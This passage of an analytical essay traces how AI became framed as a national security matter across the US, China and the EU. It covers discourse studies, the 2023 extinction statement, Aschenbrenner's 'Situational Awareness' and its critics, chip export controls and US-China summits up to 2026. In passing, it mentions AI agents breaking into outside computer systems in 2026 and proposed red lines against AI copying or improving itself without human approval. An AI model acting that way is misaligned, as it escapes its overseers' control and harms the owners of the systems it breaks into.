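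They also considered whether the president's party explains the pattern, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership included a plan to protect the American advantage, but his 2020 order on AI in federal agencies was closer to risk-based framing. Their main examples could not have settled the question, because the institution and the administration changed together. The commission and the research service wrote under Trump, and the White House and State Department texts came from Biden's term.

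Scientists mostly described AI as a threat to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" but asked for international governance rather than emergency powers. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI came closer to framing AI as a security threat. Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception because he wanted to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China.

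The meetings brought together Chinese and Western scientists, who were unlikely to sign a text that named either side as the enemy. Their focus on humanity may therefore reflect what they could all accept as well as what they feared. The category is also rather broad. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include articles by skeptics who reject the idea of an existential threat, because those articles still describe smaller risks to people everywhere.

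### The same words in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask why the United States, the European Union and China all talk about "safety" and "risk" but regulate AI so differently. They compared official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction, they used a program to build a network of fifty terms, linking those that appeared in the same fifteen-word stretch of text more often than chance would predict.

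They scored the link between two terms, x and y, as

log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

where P is the share of windows that contain the term or terms. The score is 0 if the two terms meet only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. In the American texts, "safety" is in 280 of about 2,010 windows, a total that the published scores imply, and "robustness" is in 15. Chance would put "safety" in about two of those 15 windows. It is in 14 of them, which gives a score of 0.38.

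| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Term with the most links, and its share of possible links** | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| **Term best connected to other well-connected terms** | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| **Term most closely tied to "safety"** | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

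From these patterns, Guo and Zhang argue that the three jurisdictions share a vocabulary but govern different things. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before anyone can sell it. American officials treat it as an engineering system that should work reliably, and leave much of the oversight to those responsible for sectors such as education or finance. Chinese officials treat it as a service whose provider has to keep its output from disturbing social order. If this is right, all three could sign a joint declaration on "AI safety" and still have nothing in common to enforce.

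The scores make the evidence for the United States look stronger than it is, because each use of a word is counted in fifteen successive windows. In the American texts, "employment" occurs 16 times and is in 240 windows. "Robustness" is in only 15, so it occurs just once, as does "reliability", the term with the second-highest score. The European result is much better supported, since "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows. "Right" also has 18 links in the American network and 15 in the European one, which fits badly with a contrast between a European focus on rights and an American focus on markets.

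Translation causes another difficulty. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and criminal misuse. A Chinese translation could easily lose this change of emphasis. Guo and Zhang interpret the broad use of *anquan* as a sign that Beijing fuses technical safety with national security. That may well be true of Chinese policy, but some of that broad use would come from the language whatever the policy.

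Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry cannot explain the lack of coordination, because the three are not competing over a single thing. This is hard to judge from the texts they chose. Neither "China" nor "adversary" is among the leading terms they list for the United States, whereas the commission's report referred to China often. Two governments can also regulate chatbots differently at home while competing for the same advanced chips.

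### Security language for use at home

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng 2021) argues that China's central government calls AI a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Beijing sets broad goals for AI but leaves much of the work to local officials, who look to the central government for direction. Claiming that national survival is at stake can help China's leaders get the effort they need from others, though they rarely need an audience's permission for exceptional measures.

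According to Zeng, long-standing anxiety about China's technology and the leadership's concern for its own hold on power make such claims persuasive in China, and rivalry with the United States adds to both. Zeng also warns that security language may win over audiences at home but could turn the industry inward and make it more nationalistic, which would damage the global leadership that Beijing wants.

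The success of ChatGPT added to Chinese officials' fears, according to Zeng (2025) in *ChatGPT as a security threat*. They worried about falling behind the United States and about what such a system might do to the country's ideology and the security of the regime. They responded to the second worry with rules on generative AI meant to preserve domestic stability. These rules are a form of restraint because they limit what Chinese companies can offer the public, but they address content more than dangerous abilities.

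In this case, the government is partly protecting the Communist Party's rule, and it sees danger in the technology's output as well as in a foreign power, so the case does not fit neatly under either protecting the nation or protecting humanity. A government can therefore limit AI at home as a security threat while competing hard with its rival.

### Which parts of AI become security matters most easily

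In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) predicts that claims of a threat to survival will succeed more easily for some kinds of AI than for others. Max distinguishes "low AGI", commercial systems the public can use, from "high AGI", systems that states build for military or intelligence work. The names come from an old distinction in international relations between high politics, which concerns survival, and low politics, which covers matters such as trade.

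The reasoning depends on a psychological theory that people think concretely about things close to them and abstractly about things far away. A programmer who uses a commercial model every day knows what mistakes it makes and can compare a minister's warning with that experience. Hardly anyone has used a rival state's classified military system, so people have little experience with which to judge an official's claim that it threatens the nation.

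Max lists three conditions that would help officials turn commercial AI into a security matter. The technology might come closer to giving a decisive military advantage. The state might move advanced work into classified programs, leaving fewer outsiders able to question its claims. A wider rivalry might already have made the audience receptive to such claims. Max considers the October 2022 American restrictions on chip exports to China a success of this kind, and expects European companies with profitable business in China to be harder to persuade.

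Nobody has tested these predictions, and Max presents them as questions for future research. The point about secrecy is convincing, since classifying a program shuts out most of the people who could contradict the government. The effect of experience is less certain, because some of the most alarmed people in the field work on the models every day. Max also expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive hostility over military AI, as European trade and energy links with Russia survived the crisis that began in 2014. But European countries cut most of their imports of Russian gas after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which suggests such cooperation may last only until the rivalry becomes a war.

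### The second Trump administration

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded texts only up to 2024. Research on Trump's second term relies more on close reading than on counting, so its results are harder to compare with theirs. *Winning the AI Race?* (Hine and Floridi, 2025) examines the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which promised a "road map to win the race".

Hine and Floridi found that the Trump administration's AI policy mostly continued several earlier administrations' strategy of American leadership, but in harsher language. Trump's officials added culture-war demands, such as "ideologically neutral" models, and a more formal alliance against China.

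Other researchers see a bigger change. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) contrasts this with the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Abiri notes that AI companies used similar security language when the administration asked for advice on its plan. Google, for example, wrote that policy decisions would settle a "global AI competition".

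Race language was common before Trump returned to office, and Democrats used it too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds a theme it calls AI nationalism. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wanted to regulate AI in "the American way", and the head of one AI company warned senators against copying China's state-driven rules. In these exchanges, speakers treated China more as an example of how not to regulate than as a military threat.

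By mid-2026 the White House had changed its tone. An executive order of June 2 asked developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, and told national security agencies to design a way to evaluate the risks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* calls the order a notable evolution, though sharing is voluntary. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think the administration still puts innovation first but now intervenes more on national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) supports that reading, since it announces the new measures and also praises the president for removing Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

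Neither explanation of the earlier American texts fully accounts for these changes. The White House stressed risk in 2023 and the race in 2025, so an institution's mandate does not fully determine its language. Party is not a complete explanation either, because officials under the same president paid more attention to the models' dangers within about a year. More capable models are a plausible third cause.

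A country's classification also depends on which document is scored. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the national strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and grouped the American Action Plan with the strategies of Denmark, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh. They say the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States in a different group. None of the eight themes is security, so their scores could not reflect the plan's most striking feature, its talk of a race for dominance.

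### From words to acceptance and policy

Counting security language can show that someone made a securitizing move, but showing that an audience accepted it requires other evidence, such as votes, budgets or opinion polls. *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (Roll Call, 2026) cites a RAND survey from the spring of 2025 in which 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". But people can want their country to lead without wanting emergency measures. Congress may also matter more than the public as an audience, because it can grant money and powers.

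Roll Call reports that members of Congress in both parties invoke the AI race with China to justify very different policies. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, cited China's new coal-fired power plants as a reason to fear that the United States was about to lose. A researcher who counted legislators' references to China would find agreement but learn little about which bills they supported.

Official language can also differ from what governments do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which examines 35 speeches and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, warns that public framing can shape an agenda without reflecting what officials do. Guo and Zhang similarly concede that their policy texts record how governments intend to regulate AI, not how they enforce the rules.

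The language of Biden's order was mostly about risk and regulation, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare its reporting requirements for developers of large models to ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. But the legal authority for those requirements came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. A count of the order's wording can miss this link to national security. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

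## How safety advocates' warnings were taken up

In May 2023, several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Eighteen months later, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a new Manhattan Project to build AGI. Both groups assumed that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, and safety advocates have argued since then about whether their warnings helped cause the race they feared.

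The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had unusually broad support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A member of Congress, a former head of disarmament at the UN and several professors at Chinese universities also signed, though Meta's leaders did not. The statement presented humanity as the thing to protect and named no country as an enemy. But it proposed no remedy, which probably made it easier to sign. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought a security claim needed to include a way out as well as a threat, and the statement left readers to work out the solution themselves.

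The comparison with nuclear war could suggest either arms control or a crash program, and Hendrycks meant arms control. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for global action, pointing out that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He also wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. That precedent is less reassuring than he intended, because in 1939 those conversations led Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about a German bomb, and the American program grew out of that warning.

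OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before the statement, proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, test it against safety standards and restrict its deployment. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. Such a limit would have been restraint, because it would have bound OpenAI too. But the company's leaders also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A government that believed their claims about superintelligence but doubted that the agency would ever exist had an obvious reason to want to build superintelligence first.

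### Dangers that security officials already knew

Security agencies already had people working on biological weapons and hacking, but no department devoted to human extinction. In July 2023, eight weeks after signing the statement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years. He was particularly worried that AI models would enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. Abiri notes that Amodei also argued that pausing AI development in the United States would only hand the power of AI to adversaries with different values.

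Officials found the warning about biological weapons much easier to act on than the warning about extinction. They didn't have to believe in superintelligence to worry about a model that could help someone make anthrax, and they could require safeguards against terrorists while refusing to slow down for the sake of an agreement with China. But they could also act on the biological warning without doing anything about loss of control.

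In February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and assess advanced models with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

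Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair said that it had focused on security from the start. The new name may therefore have changed how others saw the work more than the work itself. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that danger might also come from the models themselves, citing an international report led by Bengio. Loss of control was thus still a stated concern after the renaming, though Kyle mentioned it only after the weapons and crimes.

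The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interprets the defense partnership as a sign that Britain was turning toward military use of advanced AI. That goes further than the announcement, which said the partnership would assess risks. Still, a laboratory that tests models for the military would be well placed to help the military adopt them.

The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as relief for innovators. The center would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and would also examine adversaries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence. In both countries, officials emphasized the parts of the safety agenda in which a hostile person or government was behind the danger, as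 Wæver's account of security would suggest.

### "Situational Awareness" and its critics

Aschenbrenner gave officials a way to combine fear of superintelligence with fear of China. He had worked at OpenAI on the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he called this problem unsolved but solvable, and warned that failure could be catastrophic. He also argued that the survival of "the free world" was at stake because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the American government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

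He linked the two fears by arguing that a country one or two years ahead could take an extra six months for safety research at the most dangerous stage, while a country only a month or two ahead could not. He thought a safety treaty was fanciful, because any state that broke it might win a decisive advantage before the others could respond.

People well outside the AI safety community read the essay. Ivanka Trump shared it on social media, and *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) credits Aschenbrenner with outsize influence from Silicon Valley to Washington. He also started a hedge fund, which by then managed about $1.5 billion. According to Transformer, it invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, so he stands to gain if governments follow his advice.

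Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, replied in July 2024 with *Against Aschenbrenner*. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the situation he claimed to describe. Drawing on Sears's theory that national framing tends to defeat appeals to humanity, Futerman counted words in Aschenbrenner's essay. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity.

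Word counts can mislead, since a chapter about losing control of AI can warn everyone without using the word "humanity". Futerman's better evidence is the scenario Aschenbrenner said he feared most, in which the main danger is an adversary, such as China, that steals the crucial model just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

Futerman also found the case against pausing circular. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could not pause because it was competing with China, and then that it had to treat AI as a national security matter because it could not pause. He never seriously examined a moratorium or a joint international project. Futerman added that if AGI required as much money as Aschenbrenner predicted, only a government that saw an emergency would pay for it, so declaring the emergency would bring AGI closer. This last argument has weakened since 2024, because American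 companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers, as Transformer reports, without waiting for a government project.

Futerman was more hopeful about a treaty. Unlike the bomb in 1946, superintelligence does not exist yet, so neither side would have to disarm first, and neither can be sure of winning a race. Negotiators also drafted and debated the Baruch Plan in about a year, which partly answers the objection that there is too little time for a treaty, although they did not reach an agreement in that year.

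Stephen Clare, a researcher who replied in the essay's comments, objected that Futerman treated the choice as one between stories and gave too little attention to incentives. He argued that if a treaty is unstable because states gain so much by cheating, describing AI as a threat to humanity will not make the treaty stable. Clare also pointed out that Aschenbrenner valued American leadership partly because he thought it would leave room for many different values, rather than because he was sure American values were right.

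Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage on treaties. He replied that an agreement between states mainly concerned with their own defense might be more stable than Aschenbrenner expected, and that telling everyone a treaty must fail could help make it fail. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation. But he thought Futerman still had to show that national framing was more dangerous than a failed attempt at cooperation, which might spread the technology or leave an authoritarian government in a strong position. Futerman had not shown this, and Sears's cases were too few to settle the question.

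Other readers had a more practical objection. They argued that many Republicans associated AI safety with left-wing politics and might listen only to security officials, so somebody with power would at least hear a warning about China. Futerman answered that testing, technical standards and company safety policies could continue as ordinary politics, without either kind of emergency. His critics were right that a warning needs an audience able to act, but officials who pay attention to AI will not necessarily worry about losing control of it.

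Some of Aschenbrenner's defenders also thought he was right about China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls China an aggressive adversary with enough talent, energy and, for now, access to chips to be a genuine competitor. That supports guarding American laboratories, and the report warns that Chinese-made components could hide sabotage tools in a national project's data centers. None of this shows that China was trying to build superintelligence first.

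### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) called on Congress, as its first recommendation, to create a crash program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of almost all others. The recommendation does not mention how anyone would control AGI.

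The commission's key findings on AI do not mention AGI either. They describe China as investing heavily in AI, including its military uses, with mixed success. The United States led in models and total computing power and, with its allies, had better chips. The case for a national program to race to AGI therefore rested on China's general ambition in technology, without evidence of a Chinese AGI program.

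*Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary from that week, calls the commission well respected in Washington and says every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at the news. Some people suspected Aschenbrenner's influence. He may have inspired the recommendation on AGI, since the timing fits and *America's Superintelligence Project* cites the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and his essay together. But he can't have started the inquiry that led to the recommendation, because the commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before his essay came out.

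By March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the largest companies were linking many of their requests to national security. Abiri collects their submissions.

| Company | How it described the stakes | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from a patchwork of state rules |
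| **Google** | A "global AI competition" | Federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models |
| **Anthropic** | China's progress on powerful systems with military uses | Government capacity to test powerful models quickly, more energy, and fewer barriers to rapid deployment |
| **Amazon** | American economic and national security interests | Policies that favor open markets and "technological dynamism" |

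OpenAI had changed its position the most. In 2023 its leaders wanted an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict their use, but in 2025 the company wanted a voluntary arrangement with its own government. Transformer found more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal, including a request to loosen copyright limits on training data. Anthropic kept more of the earlier safety agenda in its submission, asking the government to build its own ability to test models.

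The companies were writing to an administration that already aimed for AI dominance, so they had good reason to use its vocabulary. But the change had begun before Trump returned to office. In August 2024, Werner described how AI laboratories had moved over two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about what China would do if it got ahead. She thought this was almost the only message that could still win funding from both parties, and noted that rivalry with China had also helped climate investments pass.

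### How safe is safe enough?

Another criticism is that safety language made it easier to use unreliable AI in the military. Engineers usually judge a dangerous system against a risk limit that society has accepted. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target of 0.1. He thought engineers should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept.

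In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over both jobs, using the engineers' terms but changing their meanings. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Under the strictest standard level, a protective system may fail no more than once in ten thousand times it is needed. AI developers have used the same term for arguments that a model will not undermine its safeguards or "cause large-scale catastrophe", without setting a maximum probability of failure or defining a catastrophe.

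Khlaaf and Myers West think this matters most when armed forces buy general-purpose models. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon reveals little about how often it would misidentify a target. They criticize a Pentagon task force for evaluating models by their broad abilities, and note that its successor was created to experiment rapidly. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent vulnerabilities and were "not recommended for operational use cases". If officials accept that China will win unless they hurry, they have a reason to ignore such warnings. Hegseth's later order shows how this can happen. In it, he used the advocates' term "alignment" to explain which risk the military should accept.

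The argument is strong on military standards but weaker on who is to blame. Khlaaf and Myers West group the safety organizations with the companies, although many advocates wanted slower development and the 2023 statement did not ask any army to adopt AI. Even a vague company policy can be an improvement where no rule existed. The two researchers also treat the danger of AI acting on its own as largely speculative, a view that has become harder to defend since AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Both work at the AI Now Institute, so their paper and the institute's statement on the British renaming are not independent assessments.

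### Did the advocates bring this about?

Safety advocates did not start the shift toward treating AI as a security matter. China published its plan for AI leadership in 2017. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, and that October Xi Jinping urged officials to occupy the high ground in AI. These events came before the 2023 statement and did not depend on the idea that AI might cause human extinction.

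The commission's report treats batteries, quantum computers and biotechnology as part of the same strategic contest as AI, and asks Congress to restrict Chinese batteries and humanoid robots. It includes batteries even though nobody had warned that they might cause human extinction. American officials would therefore very likely have treated AI as a national security matter even if safety advocates had said nothing.

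Advocates are also hard to separate from promoters. Altman signed the extinction statement and co-wrote the proposal for an international authority, but he had been warning intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project since 2017. If he counts as a safety advocate, at least one advocate was raising the alarm about China early on.

There is better evidence that advocates made the turn easier and influenced its direction. Citing a WIRED report, Transformer traces the October 2022 controls on chip exports to a few officials and researchers. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research centers that advised the Biden administration and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Some officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would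 arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, which makes its account of the foundation's influence somewhat more credible, since it had little to gain by exaggerating that influence.

After the change of administration, several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near but kept the language of a race with China. They took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, preferred that Chinese systems run on American chips rather than have China make its own. Talk of a race therefore did not require believing that AGI was near, but that belief does seem to have strengthened the case for cutting off China's chips.

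A proposal to race to AGI itself would be harder to imagine if safety advocates had not spent years arguing that AGI was possible and would change everything. They warned that AI would become immensely powerful and that people might lose control of it, but a listener could accept the first claim and dismiss the second. The alarm about poison gas in the 1920s also had effects that the people who raised it did not intend, and Meselson kept quiet about germ weapons to avoid that risk.

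Staying silent would also have had drawbacks for advocates, and it probably would not have kept the idea secret. Companies had to tell investors what they were trying to build, and governments could see the models improving. Charlie Harrison, another commenter on Futerman's essay, suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as anyone's rhetoric. Most likely, the technological rivalry would have come anyway, but advocates influenced how soon officials took AGI seriously and what they did about it. The size of that influence remains uncertain because nobody can observe how the decade would have gone without them.

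### Warnings that kept humanity first

While some advocates turned to national security, the Chinese and Western scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety continued to address both governments. They also offered more specific remedies than the 2023 statement had. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they asked countries to agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies and to develop ways of verifying each other's safety claims. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, the same week the White House announced its plan to win the AI race.

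In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Unlike the 2023 statement, it proposed a way to avoid the danger. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with leading Chinese computer scientists. So did Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Their support suggests that people with national security experience do not always favor racing. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign this call for a ban, which would have stopped their companies from pursuing superintelligence.

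Appeals to humanity still met with suspicion. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a Meta-funded policy group said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side.

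## What governments have done since 2022

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first of those talks in September 2026. Over the next two months, Trump and Xi agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the American account, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. During the same period, Washington tightened its limits on the chips China can use, and Beijing drafted limits on the AI technology that Chinese companies can send abroad.

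A measure counts as restraint only if a state accepts a limit on its own actions. Few of the main measures since 2022 meet that test.

| Measure | Who was to be protected, and from what | Whose activity it limits | Can others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American chip controls, from October 2022** | The United States, from China's armed forces and AI industry | Chinese buyers and their suppliers | Partly. Smuggling and rented computing power are hard to trace |
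| **Bletchley declaration, November 2023** | People everywhere, from advanced AI | Nobody's | It contains no limit to check |
| **Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024** | Everyone, from a nuclear war that a machine starts | Both countries' nuclear commands | No |
| **AI Action Plan, July 2025** | The American lead, from China | Mainly regulators and exporters | It sets almost no limits on developers |
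| **Genesis Mission, November 2025** | The American lead in science and technology | Nobody's | It contains no limit to check |
| **Washington summit, September 2026** | Both countries, from AI incidents and misunderstandings | Nobody's | Neither side has published what it must report |
| **China's draft export controls, October 2026** | China's technology, and others from its misuse | Chinese exporters | Beijing can check its own companies |
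| **Shenzhen understanding, November 2026** | Both countries, from military action without human involvement | Both armed forces | Neither side has announced a method |

### Four years of chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machinery for making advanced ones. The rules also covered many chips that foreign companies made with American technology. Officials said China's armed forces could use such chips to design weapons and make battlefield decisions faster.

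The first rules applied to chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered China the A800, which calculated as fast as a restricted chip but had slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed and judged chips by processing power instead. In December 2024 it also restricted high-speed memory. American regulators had to keep revising this limit even though they wrote it alone and could enforce it under American law. Two rival governments with a similar limit in a treaty would have to negotiate every revision.

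Trump has been more willing to bargain over the controls. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he approved sales of the more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for 25 percent. A government that thought these chips threatened the nation's survival would be unlikely to sell them for a share of the revenue. The deals look like a partial return to ordinary bargaining, which Wæver would call desecuritization.

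On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new measures extend to overseas data centers where Chinese organizations rent computing power. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a license. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

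Officials know which licenses they have granted, but they know much less about where chips go after the first sale. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Rented computing is even harder to police because no chip crosses a border.

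None of this limits what American laboratories build, and the declared purpose of the controls is to keep one country ahead.

### Speeding up at home

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than ninety federal actions, most meant to remove obstacles. The administration wanted faster permits for data centers, less federal money for states with AI rules it considered burdensome, and packages of American chips and software for allies to buy. These measures count as racing because the administration justified them by citing the AI race.

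The plan also called for some precautions, including research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. This requirement would protect people in other countries too, but it would restrict biologists rather than AI developers.

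In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which puts the Energy Department in charge of a shared AI platform for science. The national laboratories are to combine their supercomputers with the government's research data, train scientific models, and use AI agents to test ideas and automate research. In the order, Trump described a race for technological dominance and compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the commission that called for a new Manhattan Project wanted it to build AGI. Genesis is aimed at subjects such as energy, materials and biotechnology, so it is a much less direct bid for superintelligence than the comparison suggests. Congress will largely decide the size of the effort, because an executive order cannot appropriate money.

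The United States has also been organizing its allies. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about the agreement on November 16, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that no one should form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to China News Service. China was not part of the agreement, so this position also served its national interest.

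### Beijing's own list

Exactly a month before Mao spoke, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft with large exceptions. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The controls would not cover technology that developers had already made public, and new open-source releases would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

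China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exceptions partly fit that aim. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a suspicious customer, but not once the customer has a copy, and nobody can recall a model that is already public.

But the draft would also help China keep valuable technology from its rivals, and it sets no limit on what Chinese laboratories may develop. Like the American chip controls, it is therefore not a form of restraint. Both governments now treat parts of AI as strategic goods that should not leave the country without permission, although China has left itself more room to spread its models abroad.

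### Declarations before 2026

The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 agreed to identify shared risks, build national policies around them and keep meeting, but they did not agree to limit anything. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese about American restrictions. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

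In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It added little to US commitments, because the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check that it is keeping the promise. The promise may not need much inspection, because a government that let software launch its missiles would risk its own destruction if the software failed. The harder problem is that AI could shape the decision before a human makes it. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning that an AI system had compiled and ranked by urgency, and the order to fire would still count as a human decision.

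### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Before the first meeting, in Beijing, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. The leaders announced several new channels for consultation, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much these would achieve.

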